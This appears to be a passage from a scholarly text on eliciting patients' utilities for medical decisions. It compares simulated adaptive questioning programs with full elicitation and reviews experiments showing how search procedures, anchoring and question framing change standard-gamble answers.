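An interviewer who wants only a good decision can ask fewer questions than it takes to elicit all of a patient's utilities. How many fewer depends on the patients, the options and the loss the interviewer will accept. Researchers have mostly estimated the number with simulated interviews, in which a program with a complete utility function answers as a person with those utilities would. When the interview ends, the researchers calculate how much worse the recommended option is than the best one. Doing this for a real patient would require eliciting all her utilities first.

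Some researchers take the utility functions from real people who have already sat through a full interview. Others generate them at random.

### Grouping women by the advice they need

In work first presented in 1998, Chajewska and colleagues used the utilities that Kuppermann had collected from pregnant women. Her database held 70 utility functions, 55 of which had a value for all 22 outcomes. The researchers reasoned that a new patient probably resembles some earlier ones, so a program only has to find out which.

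They measured resemblance by the advice that two women need. Let a and b be two women's utility functions. The *utility loss* to the first woman from following the second one's best strategy is

L(a, b) = EUₐ(best strategy for a) − EUₐ(best strategy for b)

where EUₐ is expected utility calculated with the first woman's utilities. The distance between the two women is the average of L(a, b) and L(b, a).

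The choice between surgery and a drug shows how this distance differs from the gap between the utilities themselves. Surgery has an expected utility of 0.90, and the drug has 0.5 + 0.5u, where u is the utility of living with the condition. Patients with utilities of 0.99 and 0.81 both do best with the drug, so the distance between them is zero. Patients with utilities of 0.85 and 0.70 are closer in their utilities but need different treatments. The first would lose 0.025 by having surgery and the second would lose 0.05 by taking the drug, so their distance is the average, 0.0375. The measure also gives little weight to rare outcomes, because they hardly affect expected utility.

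The program starts with each woman in her own group. It merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances, and repeats until it reaches the number of groups the researchers want. The distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. Each group then gets a *prototype*, the member whose best strategy causes the smallest total loss when everyone in the group follows it.

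The chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the best strategy can change with age even if the utilities do not. Chajewska and colleagues therefore grouped the women four times, once each for a teenage mother and for mothers aged 25, 35 and 45. They used all 55 women each time, which assumes that a woman's utilities don't depend on her age.

Their model allowed 18 strategies, but only four were best for anyone in the database. The same four were best at every age, although the number of women each one suited changed. One strategy suited women who were relatively untroubled by the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome, and another suited women who were very averse to it. A third suited women who feared having a child with Down's syndrome and aborting a healthy fetus equally. The last suited a woman who also greatly feared aborting a healthy fetus and placed a high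 value on early knowledge. The researchers call these descriptions very crude, because women with the same best strategy sometimes had very different utilities.

Fifty-five women are too few to rule out a fifth useful strategy. If 2% of pregnant women needed one, a random sample of 55 would contain none of them about a third of the time. A program built from a sample without them would never recommend the strategy, however carefully a new patient answered.

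### Building a tree of questions

Chajewska and colleagues used a *decision tree*, a standard classification tool, to place a new patient in a group. The tree is a branching list of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question and each path ends at a group.

The program builds the tree from the database. It considers all 231 comparisons between two of the 22 outcomes. It also considers yes/no gamble questions about each outcome, with p set at values that women in the database had given. For each question, it divides the women by how they would answer and checks how well this separates the groups. The measure is *entropy*, which for a set of women is

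−Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of them who belong to group i. Entropy is zero when all the women belong to one group.

Suppose 40 women belong to two groups of equal size, so the entropy of their group membership is 1 bit. One question divides them into two sets of 20, each with 18 women from one group and two from the other. The entropy of each set is 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. The program picks the question with the largest gain, then repeats this within each set until every set contains women from only one group.

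The program avoids gambles at probabilities where women's utilities cluster, and chooses probabilities in the gaps where it can. A woman whose utility is almost exactly 0.975 would find a gamble at 0.975 very hard to judge, so her answer would be unreliable. The rule also favours comparisons between outcomes, which are easier than gambles.

The researchers print two of the trees, one for teenagers that needs at most six questions and one for 45-year-olds that needs at most five. The most important question for a teenager is about having no test and a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk of Down's syndrome is so low at that age that only an extreme utility for this outcome can change the usual advice to do nothing. For a 45-year-old, attitudes to abortion and miscarriage matter more, because she is more likely to consider a test that could cause a miscarriage.

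The trees need more than the two yes/no questions that could separate four groups if each divided them cleanly, because no single outcome separates women who need different advice. For the same reason, the program gave better advice when Chajewska and colleagues used more than four groups, even though it had only four strategies to recommend. Dividing women who need the same strategy into several groups makes each group easier to recognise. With too many groups, the tree began to fit chance features of the sample and the advice got worse again.

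To test the method, the researchers built trees with data from some of the women, then used the trees to advise the others. The average loss fell steadily as they included more women's data. It was higher for 45-year-olds than for younger women, probably because small differences in utility are more likely to change the best strategy at that age. The method sets no limit on the loss to an individual patient. The researchers suggested calculating a limit for each end point of the tree and asking more questions wherever it was too high.

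### The adaptive interview on the same data

Chajewska, Koller and Parr tested their value-of-information program on 51 utility functions from Kuppermann's study. They used *five-fold cross-validation*, which means dividing the women into five sets, estimating the prior from four of them and interviewing the fifth, so that no woman's answers were used to estimate the prior for her own interview. They repeated the test for every possible age of the mother.

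The program stopped when the expected loss fell below a threshold, and the researchers tried two thresholds. The ranges in the table show how the averages varied with the mother's age.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest questions | 2 | 3 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

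The stricter threshold is worth its extra questions mainly because it reduces the largest losses. A loss of 0.28 is as bad as moving 28 percentage points of probability from the best outcome, a healthy baby, to the worst, the woman's own death. At the stricter threshold, the largest loss was about a third of that size.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr compared their results with those of the earlier question trees. Their average loss was similar to that of the trees at the looser threshold and substantially lower at the stricter one. But interviews at the stricter threshold averaged 5.9 to 9.0 questions, about as many as the longest path in either printed tree, or more.

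The program's expected loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so it tended to ask too many questions. Its prior was also very simple, because the researchers had only a small database and so treated the utilities of different outcomes as independent. With a larger database, the same method might need fewer questions.

The researchers call the counts surprisingly small for a model with 108 outcomes. Kuppermann's interview covered only 22 outcomes, so it is more cautious to compare the counts with full elicitation of 22. Even by that comparison, the longest adaptive interview took 16 yes/no questions, while bisecting every utility to a width of 0.05 takes 100.

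The questions were also easier than those in an ordinary standard gamble, because the probability in the gamble was on average farther from the woman's indifference probability. The average distance was 0.41 in the first question, 0.21 in the second and 0.13 in the third. Over 20 questions, it was 0.21. Five rounds of bisection on utilities spread evenly over the scale give an average distance of about 0.10.

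Under the error model used earlier, a woman who makes a mistake 10% of the time at a distance of 0.2 would answer the first question (distance 0.41) wrongly about 1% of the time, the second (0.21) about 9% of the time and the third (0.13) about 19% of the time.

### Bidders and travellers with random utilities

A database limits researchers to one decision and a few dozen people, but with randomly generated utilities they can simulate as many interviews as they like on problems of any size.

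Wang and Boutilier tested their regret rules on a program that bids in several auctions at once. The program can make a low, medium or high bid for each item, and a higher bid is more likely to win but costs more. With three items, there are 27 ways to bid and eight possible outcomes, one for each set of items the user might win; with four items, there are 81 ways to bid and 16 outcomes. They ran 40 interviews for each rule, with up to 40 questions in each, and drew every utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

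After each answer, the simulations recorded the minimax regret and the true regret, which is what this particular user would lose by accepting the current recommendation. The two measures suggested very different minimum interview lengths.

With three items and the maximum expected improvement rule, average true regret fell below 10% within five questions and was close to zero within 20. Average minimax regret, the guaranteed upper limit on true regret, fell more slowly, dropping below 0.1 within 20 questions and reaching 0.04 within 40.

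Forty questions are also enough to bisect each of the eight utilities five times, which would leave every utility in an interval of width 0.05. If the interviewer used the midpoints, her estimate of each option's expected utility would be wrong by at most 0.025, so the option she recommended could fall short of the best one by at most 0.05. For this small problem, 40 adaptive questions therefore give about the same guarantee as full elicitation. The adaptive interview saves questions only if the user accepts a recommendation that is probably good before the program can prove that it is.

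The other two rules did much worse. Under maximin improvement, every interview stalled within five questions, with an average minimax regret of 0.8 and an average true regret of 0.3. Maximum average improvement also stalled often, and its average minimax regret was still 0.18 after 40 questions. Randomly chosen questions did better than that in the three-item problem, but with four items they fell behind maximum average improvement. Maximum expected improvement was again the best of the three.

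Because the simulated bidders' utilities are uniform and independent, a bidder may prefer winning nothing to winning all three items for free, and its utility for one set of items gives no information about its utility for another. Real bidders mostly prefer having more items, so a program that assumed this could ask fewer questions. The results are therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting how many questions a real bidder would need.

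In Wang and Boutilier's second problem, the program chose among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco. Each of the 64 outcomes combined the delay, whether the traveller missed a connection, the journey to the hotel and whether the hotel gave away the room. With uniform utilities, maximum expected improvement again did much better than random questions.

The researchers then made the travellers more alike by drawing each utility from a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 0.03 (a standard deviation of about 0.17). They also gave the program a rough approximation of that distribution to help it choose questions. True regret fell to zero within four questions in all 40 interviews.

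The most striking count in these simulations, four questions for 64 outcomes, is due in large part to how similar the travellers were. An airline could recommend the flight that is best for the average traveller without asking anything, but Wang and Boutilier did not test this. They compared their rule with random questions, after which the program still chose the flight by minimax regret and made no use of what travellers had in common. The result shows that a good prior helps to choose questions, but not how much the questions improved on the recommendation the prior alone would give.

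### Planning ahead, and answers with mistakes

Boutilier was unusual in letting his simulated users make mistakes, with a probability of 3% per answer. He tested his planning method on problems with four, seven and 20 outcomes, and on the four-item auction. He reports that the program generally asked few questions, but he gives no systematic counts. He mainly measured how far the program's approximate values departed from the equation that exact values would satisfy. In the smallest problem, the average departure was about 2.5%.

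He shows two interviews for the seven-outcome example, where following the myopic rule means asking no questions and recommending the safe option. In one, the program asked whether the sixth outcome's utility was below 0.9, then asked the same about the fifth. Neither was, so it recommended the gamble between those two outcomes. In the other, the sixth, fourth and third outcomes all had utilities below 0.9. This left the first and second as the only possible pair, so the program needed only three questions.

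The penalty for asking a question has a large effect on these counts. In the four-outcome problem, Boutilier deducted 0.08 for each question, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, so a question was worth asking only if it was expected to improve the final choice considerably. In the auction, he deducted 0.01. A low question count at 0.08 therefore partly reflects the size of the penalty, and a clinic would have to set its own penalty according to how much it values a patient's time and effort.

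### Sixty billion cars

Braziunas and Boutilier tested their local questions on the car-rental problem described earlier. They drew 30 utility functions from each of three kinds of prior and simulated 100 questions for each function.

Choosing questions by their value of information at least halved the average loss within 50 questions, while random questions reduced it by at most 20% within 100 questions. The size of the initial loss depended on the prior. With uniform priors, the program's first recommendation was about 13% worse than the best car, so halving the loss still leaves a noticeable one. With the bell-shaped priors, the first recommendation was only slightly more than 2% worse, so the interview could improve it very little.

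A new customer would have to answer up to 26 questions about whole cars in addition to the fifty. These extra questions find the utilities that put the 13 factors on a common scale. The simulation assumes that the program already has those utilities.

After 20 to 30 questions on average, no single question had any value under the myopic rule, so some of the 50 questions were chosen at random. A program that looked further ahead might have made better use of them.

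### Choices that follow one another

In many decisions, the person chooses again after seeing what happens. Benabbou and Perny, in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, simulated decisions in which two-way choices alternate with chance events. Their largest problems had nine choices and nine chance events. A complete plan has to cover every possible course of events, so each of these problems has 2⁵¹¹ possible plans.

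The program works backwards from the last choices. At each choice, it asks yes/no gamble questions until one branch is good enough, then discards the other branches and moves to the previous choice. It always asks about the outcome whose utility is most uncertain and sets the gamble in the middle of the remaining range. The program guarantees a limit on the final plan's maximum regret.

With a permitted loss of 0.1, the program needed an average of 12.1 questions for problems with eight steps and 23.0 for those with 18. With a permitted loss of 0.05, it needed 17.0 and 27.4. Each average is over 30 interviews. From eight steps to 18, the number of plans grew from 2¹⁵ to 2⁵¹¹, but the average number of questions less than doubled.

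This is possible because the outcomes were amounts on a single scale, such as profits. Benabbou and Perny assumed that more is always better and that utility rises along a smooth curve, so an answer about one amount also restricts the utilities of the others. In their illustrations, five weights that add up to 1 determine the curve. That leaves four unknown numbers, so 23 questions is not an especially low count. The result does not carry over to outcomes such as miscarriage and disability, which have no natural order and no curve to connect them.

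Benabbou and Perny also tried a method that finds every plan that could be best for somebody before asking any questions. It needed fewer questions than the backward method, for example 12.2 instead of 22.3 for problems with 12 steps and a permitted loss of 0.05, probably in part because the backward method has to settle choices that may never arise under the final plan. But the two-stage method took 35 minutes of computing instead of about a second, and with 14 steps it had not finished after five hours. For a single important decision, half an hour of computing could be worthwhile to spare someone ten questions.

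### The counts side by side

The table compares these results with full elicitation by bisection to a width of 0.05. For the prenatal models, both anchors are again assumed to be among the outcomes. Wang and Boutilier drew a utility for every outcome, so all of those utilities count as unknown.

| Simulation | Utilities or parameters to find | Yes/no questions for full elicitation | Yes/no questions asked | Result |
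|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chajewska and colleagues, teenager | 20 | 100 | at most 6 | patient placed in a group |
| Chajewska and colleagues, age 45 | 20 | 100 | at most 5 | patient placed in a group |
| Chajewska, Koller and Parr, looser threshold | 106 | 530 | 2.3–3.9 on average | average loss 0.01–0.04 |
| Chajewska, Koller and Parr, stricter threshold | 106 | 530 | 5.9–9.0 on average | average loss 0.001–0.015 |
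| Wang and Boutilier, three items | 8 | 40 | 5 | average loss below 10% |
| Wang and Boutilier, three items | 8 | 40 | 40 | average guarantee of 0.04 |
| Wang and Boutilier, flights, similar travellers | 64 | 320 | 4 | no loss in any interview |
| Braziunas and Boutilier, cars | up to 378 | up to 1,890 | 50, plus scaling | average loss at least halved |
| Benabbou and Perny, 18 steps | one curve | not comparable | 23.0 on average | loss of at most 0.1 guaranteed |

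The number of outcomes is a poor predictor of interview length. The flight problem has eight times as many outcomes as the three-item auction, but its simulated travellers needed fewer questions because the program started with rough information about them. Interviews are longest when the program starts with little information about the person or has to guarantee its result. A clinic may therefore save more questions by collecting utilities from earlier patients than by improving the rule that chooses the questions.

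### Mistakes, tiredness and the next decision

Of the simulated respondents in the table, only Boutilier's make mistakes, and their 3% error rate is low compared with the 8–15% implied by the evidence on repeated risky choices. Mistakes are a particular problem in a question tree, because a patient who answers wrongly goes down the wrong branch and cannot return. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a patient has only a 53% chance of answering six questions without a mistake. The tree avoids the hardest gambles, and some mistakes do no harm because different branches can lead to the same strategy. But the published losses do not include the harm from the other mistakes. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's 2026 simulations, described earlier, did include inconsistent answers, and their program missed its accuracy target when it assumed too little error.

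Simulated respondents also never tire or change how they answer as the interview goes on, so simulations may make short interviews look worse than they are. Chajewska, Koller and Parr expect that their method could lead to better decisions than full elicitation, because patients would finish before fatigue affected their answers. In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues suggest that with each additional question, people adapt more to the task and decide in ways specific to it. Later answers would then be a worse guide to what people do outside the interview, even if they were perfectly consistent.

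Counting questions can understate the effort of an adaptive interview. A standard gamble stays with one outcome until it has found the utility, so the patient has to imagine that outcome only once. An adaptive program may ask about a miscarriage, then about a child with Down's syndrome, then about a miscarriage again. Chajewska, Koller and Parr note that answering consecutive questions about the same outcome is easier than returning to it several questions later. They suggest including this difference when estimating the effort each question takes, but their simulation treats all questions as equally demanding.

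The counts also cover only one decision. A woman who answered the questions in the teenagers' tree might have to answer new ones at 45, even if her utilities had not changed.

This is a small problem for most patients. At six questions per decision, a woman would have to face 17 different decisions about the same outcomes before she answered more than the 100 questions in a full interview. An organisation that applies one utility function to hundreds of decisions would soon pass that number, so the full interview could require fewer questions overall.

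## Experiments on how the search for indifference changes the answer

Most researchers who have tested whether the order of the questions affects real people's answers found that it does. The order makes no difference for a simulated patient, because the patient has a utility for every outcome before the interview starts and the program only has to find it.

### Titration against ping-pong

In *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) ran a randomized trial with paid, healthy volunteers, who used one of two computer programs that differed only in the search procedure. Both programs described two health states caused by Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder that can enlarge the spleen and damage the bones. One state was severe anaemia with an enlarged spleen, and the other was chronic bone pain.

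Mean utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration than with ping-pong, for both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. The standard gamble and the time trade-off also gave different results, and this difference added to the effect of the search procedure, so the mean for a single state could differ by as much as 0.28. The gap between titration and ping-pong remained when the volunteers repeated the task in the second and third weeks.

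A gap of 0.10 can reverse a recommendation. The woman choosing between surgery and a drug should take the drug if her utility for living with her condition is above 0.80. Her utility was 0.85 when measured by titration. If it had been 0.75 when measured by ping-pong, the drug's expected utility would have been 0.875, compared with 0.90 for surgery, and her doctor would have recommended surgery.

Brazier and Dolan compared the same two procedures with 58 staff and students at the University of Sheffield's medical school. One group valued four health states by ping-pong and then three more by titration. The other group valued the same states in the same order, but used titration for the first four and ping-pong for the last three. Each of the last three states differed from one of the first four by only one step on one aspect of health.

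| State | Mean by ping-pong | Mean by titration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: mild | 0.875 | 0.913 | 0.038 |
| First half: moderate | 0.647 | 0.754 | 0.107 |
| First half: severe | 0.482 | 0.612 | 0.130 |
| First half: worst possible | 0.458 | 0.596 | 0.138 |
| Second half: moderate, slightly better | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.002 |
| Second half: mild, slightly worse | 0.883 | 0.882 | −0.001 |
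| Second half: severe, slightly better | 0.626 | 0.615 | −0.011 |

In the first half, titration gave higher values than ping-pong, as in the Gaucher trial, and the difference was statistically significant for every state except the mild one. In the second half, the gap disappeared. Brazier and Dolan think that people's first valuations influenced their later ones. People who remembered their ping-pong answers would have given lower values under titration, and those who remembered their titration answers would have given higher values under ping-pong.

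The figures fit a partial influence of this kind. If titration always added a fixed amount, it would have given higher values in the second half too. If people had stuck to the level of their first answers, the group that began with ping-pong would have stayed about 0.1 below the other. The two effects seem to have cancelled out, although with about 30 people in each group, the match between the groups could be partly luck.

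When the interviewer asked people why some of their answers were inconsistent, 24 replied, most often citing confusion, including trouble remembering. A few blamed the procedures. One said that the ping-pong board "leads to more risk taking", and another that ping-pong throws you about while titration makes you more cautious. People refused to take any risk in 25 of about 200 valuations with titration and 6 of about 200 with ping-pong. Fewer people called ping-pong quite difficult (24%, compared with 41% for titration).

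Brazier and Dolan's procedures differed in more than question order, since only the ping-pong version used an interviewer. Hammerschmidt, Zeitler and colleagues (2004), in *A Comparison of Different Strategies to Collect Standard Gamble Utilities*, made a similar comparison with 92 diabetic patients and got the opposite result. Their ping-pong interview produced significantly higher utilities than their titration form.

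The Gaucher trial is the best evidence that the search procedure changes the answer, because its two programs differed only in that procedure. But an analyst could not correct for the effect by subtracting 0.10 from every titration result, since the error may be in the opposite direction in another setting.

### The first number and the visible sequence

One likely cause is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first number mentioned. Titration usually starts at the top of the scale, while ping-pong soon moves to the bottom. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, tested anchoring in an online time trade-off survey in Norway. They changed only the starting point, giving each of 484 people one of 11 first offers. They then excluded 73 people whose answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

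Among the remaining participants, raising the starting point by 0.1 on the utility scale raised the final value by about 0.02. Final values differed by 0.19 between the lowest and highest starting points, or by 0.37 with everyone included. The order of the eight health states and the distances between them hardly changed.

These results fit a simple model in which the final answer moves about a fifth of the way from the person's own value to the starting point. If the standard gamble works the same way, a woman whose utility is 0.85 would end at about 0.88 if the search started at 1.00 and at about 0.78 if it started at 0.50. The second answer is below the 0.80 threshold for her choice of treatment, although her own utility is above it.

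The first question may affect the answer more than later ones do. Spencer, Tomeny and colleagues (2018), in *Do time trade-off values fully capture attitudes*, gave 1,339 people in Britain one of four versions of the time trade-off. The versions differed in whether questions followed from earlier answers or came at random, and in whether people finished one health state before the next or switched between states. The results were similar enough to combine after the researchers dropped one state from each of two versions. All four versions opened with the same choice between ten healthy years and twenty in worse health, which may explain the similarity.

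People may also change their answers to shorten the task, as the review *Time trade-off* by Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) suggests for titration. In a standard gamble that starts at the highest probability of the good outcome, a tired person can finish early by refusing a gamble she would accept, which raises her measured utility.

People may also answer differently once they see what the questions are for. Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing preference reversals*, studied this with 250 students in Murcia, Spain. The students chose between two treatments for a fatal illness. One offered a high chance (such as 95%) of surviving in poor health, and the other a low chance (such as 30%) of surviving in better health. The students also valued each treatment separately by comparing it with gambles between full health and death. A *preference reversal*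 occurs when someone chooses one treatment but gives the other a higher value.

Two groups of 50 students valued the treatments by bisection. The first group finished one treatment before starting the next, so they could easily see that the questions were closing in on a number. The second group answered one question about each of four treatments in turn before returning to the first treatment, which hid the sequence.

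Everyone did the task three times. In the third round, the group with the visible sequence made 18 reversals in 100 comparisons. In all 18, the student chose the treatment with the low chance of survival but gave the other one a higher value. With the hidden sequence there were 14 reversals, nine in that direction and five in the other. Hiding the sequence reduced the number of reversals only slightly, but made them look more like ordinary mistakes.

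Visible ping-pong and a visible list of gambles produced the same one-sided pattern as visible bisection, but asking all the questions in random order, with the treatments mixed together, did not. Hiding the search reduced reversals for only one of the two pairs of treatments. When Pinto-Prades and colleagues combined the three rounds, visible bisection and ping-pong gave 25 reversals among 100 students for that pair, and the two hidden methods gave 12. For the other pair, both sets of methods gave 11.

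### Asking one open question

An interviewer could avoid the search by asking for the indifference probability directly. Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna (2001), in *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview*, tried this with 149 primary care patients who had symptoms of depression. Each patient answered a single open question and completed a computerized ping-pong interview, one to two weeks apart.

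The mean utility was 0.90 with the open question and 0.80 in the interview. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.54, so one set accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other. Over 90% of the patients who would accept no risk when asked the open question (a utility of 1.0) accepted some in the interview.

The three researchers conclude that single questions give utilities that are less precise and too high. The loss of precision is a serious problem for anyone advising individual patients, although some of the disagreement probably comes from the ordinary inconsistency of answers given a week or more apart. The upward bias is less certain because it assumes that the ping-pong interview gave the right answer. In the Gaucher trial, ping-pong also gave lower values than titration, by about the same amount.

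Blome, Kähler and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire*, found no such bias. They asked German patients with low-risk melanoma to write down the highest risk of death they would accept to avoid various side effects of treatment, or the return of the cancer. The mean utilities from 130 patients were within 0.02 of those in an earlier American study that used a ping-pong interview.

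The medians agreed less well. For cancer that returns after treatment and causes death, the median was 0.50 on the questionnaire and 0.71 in the interview. A median of exactly 0.50 may mean that many patients wrote down 50% because they were unsure what number to give. If so, a single open question might be good enough to estimate a population's average but not to choose one patient's treatment.

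Researchers have no true utility to compare these answers with, but they can check whether the answers predict behaviour. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues did this in *How to measure time preferences* (2013) for choices between money now and money later. Yes/no questions predicted smoking and the payment of credit card debt better than open questions did. Choosing each question based on earlier answers had no consistent advantage over a fixed sequence. The first result supports yes/no questions over open ones, to the extent that findings about money and delay apply to health and risk.

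### When people change their minds during the search

All the search procedures described so far assume that a person's preferences stay the same from the first question to the last. *Evidence for the rapid construction of preference during utility assessments* (2002) starts from the observation that people often form their preferences while they answer. If their preferences shift often, it matters whether a search is *reversible*, meaning it can return to a range it has ruled out, or *irreversible*.

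Ordinary bisection never returns to a range it has ruled out. Suppose the woman with the chronic condition first thinks mainly of her pain, and her utility for living with it is 0.70. She declines a gamble at 0.50 and accepts one at 0.75, so the program rules out everything above 0.75. She then thinks about what she would lose if she died, and her utility rises to 0.85. She declines the next two gambles, at 0.625 and 0.6875, and the program reports a utility between 0.6875 and 0.75. It recommends surgery, although she would now do better with the drug.

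Titration rules out only one step at a time, so an early answer distorts the result less. If she had worked down from 1.00 and changed her mind at 0.90, the search would still have found 0.85. But titration usually stops at the first refusal, so it would miss a change of mind after that.

Some programs also prevent people from contradicting themselves. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* describes a standard-gamble website that starts with low probabilities and works up. Someone who has accepted a gamble cannot go back to preferring the state of health when the chance of a cure increases. This prevents mistakes by people whose preferences are fixed, but it also hides changes of mind by people who are still deciding, so their consistent answers don't show whether their preferences were stable.

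One safeguard is to repeat one question for each outcome. Bisection ends with a lower and an upper limit, one of which usually comes from the last question. The interviewer can ask about the other limit again before accepting the result. The woman would now decline the gamble at 0.75, so the program would have to search higher. For 20 outcomes, this adds only 20 questions to the 100 that bisection needs, plus any further searching.

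Horstein's method can also recover, because it lowers the probability of a range without ruling it out. But it weights all answers equally, as evidence about one fixed number. If someone's preferences are still forming, the program should give more weight to recent answers.

### A stable utility or a constructed one

These results have two possible explanations. One is that people have a stable utility, and each procedure distorts their report of it. The other is that they have no such number until someone asks, and they construct it from whatever the questions bring to mind. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) is the usual reference for the second view. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture rather than to archaeology, which uncovers something already there.

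Lenert and colleagues interpret their trial as evidence that the process of asking heavily influences utilities and may even create them. One of their reasons is that the gap did not shrink over three weeks, but this is weak evidence that asking creates utilities, because a stable utility with a constant distortion would also produce a constant gap. A constant distortion is harder to reconcile with the second half of Brazier and Dolan's study, where the difference between the procedures disappeared once people had already used the other one.

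Other results suggest that people don't construct their preferences entirely on the spot. In Augestad and colleagues' study, starting points shifted the values of health states but hardly affected their order. In the Murcia experiment, students who made the same direct choice in all three rounds had fewer reversals than those who wavered (9% against 27% for one pair of treatments, and 18% against 37% for the other). Firm preferences seem to reduce the procedure's effect somewhat, though even among the consistent students nearly all the reversals went in one direction.

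A position between the two views fits this evidence best. Brazier and Dolan cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who suggested that people have "stable values of moderate complexity". Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a similar position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, where people construct their preferences at first and these become more stable with experience. Someone who has lived with an illness for years may therefore have a more definite utility for it than a healthy volunteer who has just read a description. Many people probably have a range of acceptable values, and the procedure influences which one they give.

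### What this means for adaptive questioning

If people report a stable utility with some distortion, an adaptive program that models their errors as independent is using the wrong model, and repeating questions will not help. The program would have to estimate and correct the distortion, which is difficult when even its direction varies between studies.

If people construct their utilities as they answer, they may have no definite utilities to estimate at first, and the order of the questions can influence the recommendation. A stated regret of zero then means only that the recommended option is best for the preferences the person expressed with the questions in that order. An interviewer could test for this effect by giving similar patients the questions in different orders. If the recommendations differed, the program should ask more questions or tell the patient that the options are close.

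On either view, answers to gambles far from indifference are the safest to rely on. In Chajewska, Koller and Parr's simulated interviews, the first question was on average 0.41 away from the patient's indifference probability, so a shift of 0.10 or 0.15 would rarely change the answer. By the third question the average distance was 0.13, and a shift of that size could easily change the answer. The program can therefore rule out a range fairly safely after an early answer like the first, but it should be able to return to a range it ruled out after a question close to indifference.

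A distant gamble may still anchor later answers. At the rate Augestad and colleagues found, a first offer 0.41 away would move the final value by about 0.08. Brazier and Dolan suspect that ping-pong's early jump to a 10% chance of success has a similar effect, because it presents people with a much larger risk than they were considering.

Anchoring is less of a problem when the program starts at the probability where the recommendation changes. Suppose the woman's first question is at 0.80. In the simple model, anchoring pulls her utility of 0.85 a fifth of the way towards 0.80, to 0.84, which is still above 0.80, so she gives the right answer. If an interviewer instead starts at 0.50, her utility is measured as 0.78, which is below 0.80, so the recommendation is wrong. Asking about the decision directly therefore has an advantage besides saving questions, but only for the first question,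 because she has already seen other numbers by the time she answers later ones.

Adaptive programs may also work better if they switch between outcomes. Switching takes more effort from the patient, but it hides the sequence of questions, and hiding the sequence made errors less one-sided in the Murcia experiment. Spencer and colleagues found that switching had little effect in the time trade-off, so the extra effort may be worthwhile only for some kinds of question.

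## Experiments on whether the answers are utilities

Even if an interviewer always uses the same search procedure, the answers may not be utilities. Under expected utility theory, an outcome has only one utility, so every kind of gamble question about it must give the same number. Researchers can test this without knowing anyone's true utility by asking the same people several kinds of question and comparing the results.

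### Naming a probability or naming a certain amount

In a standard gamble, the interviewer fixes the certain outcome and asks for a probability, whereas in the *certainty-equivalent method* the interviewer fixes the gamble and asks which certain outcome would be just as good. Suppose someone says that $40 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of $100. If the interviewer later asks what chance of $100 would be as good as $40 for certain, the answer should be 50%, because the comparison is the same.

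Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, gave participants linked pairs of questions of this kind, asking one type first and the other later. The four experiments covered gains and losses and both orders of questioning, and all four showed serious inconsistencies. The size of the inconsistencies depended on whether the amounts were gains or losses and on how much risk the person had accepted at first.

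These results are a problem for theories besides expected utility. If people treat a 50% chance as if it were 42%, they will like the gamble less, but equally in both questions, so their two answers should still match. Hershey and Schoemaker also found that random errors could not produce the pattern they saw.

Their preferred explanation is that people change what they compare the outcomes with. When the certain $40 stays fixed and only the probability varies, people may start to think of the $40 as already theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain $60 or lose $40. Most people give losses more weight than equal gains, a tendency known as *loss aversion*, so they ask for a higher probability of winning.

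Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, found a similar inconsistency in health. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart. In one question, the median student judged 24 years with moderate pain, some anxiety and some trouble with walking and self-care to be as good as a 68% chance of 24 healthy years, with death otherwise. In the next session, each student saw the gamble with their own probability filled in and said how many years in the same health state would be as good as the gamble. Consistent answers would have been 24, but the median was 27.

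### Comparisons without a certain option

Farquhar describes an experiment in which many people preferred $45 for certain to a 50% chance of $100, but preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $45. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, the first choice means $45 has a utility above 0.5. The second means 0.05 is greater than 0.10 × u($45), so the utility of $45 is below 0.5. The second pair of options is the first pair with both chances divided by ten, and under the axioms this change should not affect anyone's preference.

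The *certainty effect* is people's tendency to value an outcome more when they are certain to get it. One option in every standard gamble is certain, so the effect should raise the measured utilities. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* (Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) tested this by comparing standard gambles with questions in which both options were risky. The standard gambles gave substantially higher utilities.

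The students in Murcia also answered a question in which neither option was certain. They stated what chance of full health, with death otherwise, would be as good as a 35% chance of living in the described state, with death otherwise. Under expected utility theory, dividing the answer by 0.35 gives the state's utility. The table shows the medians for two states. State B differs from state A only in that the person can't work, study or do other usual activities.

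| State and duration | Utility by standard gamble | Years named in the second session | Utility with two risky options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 13 years | 0.58 | 17 | 0.46 |
| A, 24 years | 0.68 | 27 | 0.49 |
| A, 38 years | 0.72 | 42 | 0.49 |
| B, 13 years | 0.49 | 18 | 0.37 |
| B, 24 years | 0.57 | 31 | 0.37 |
| B, 38 years | 0.59 | 44 | 0.37 |

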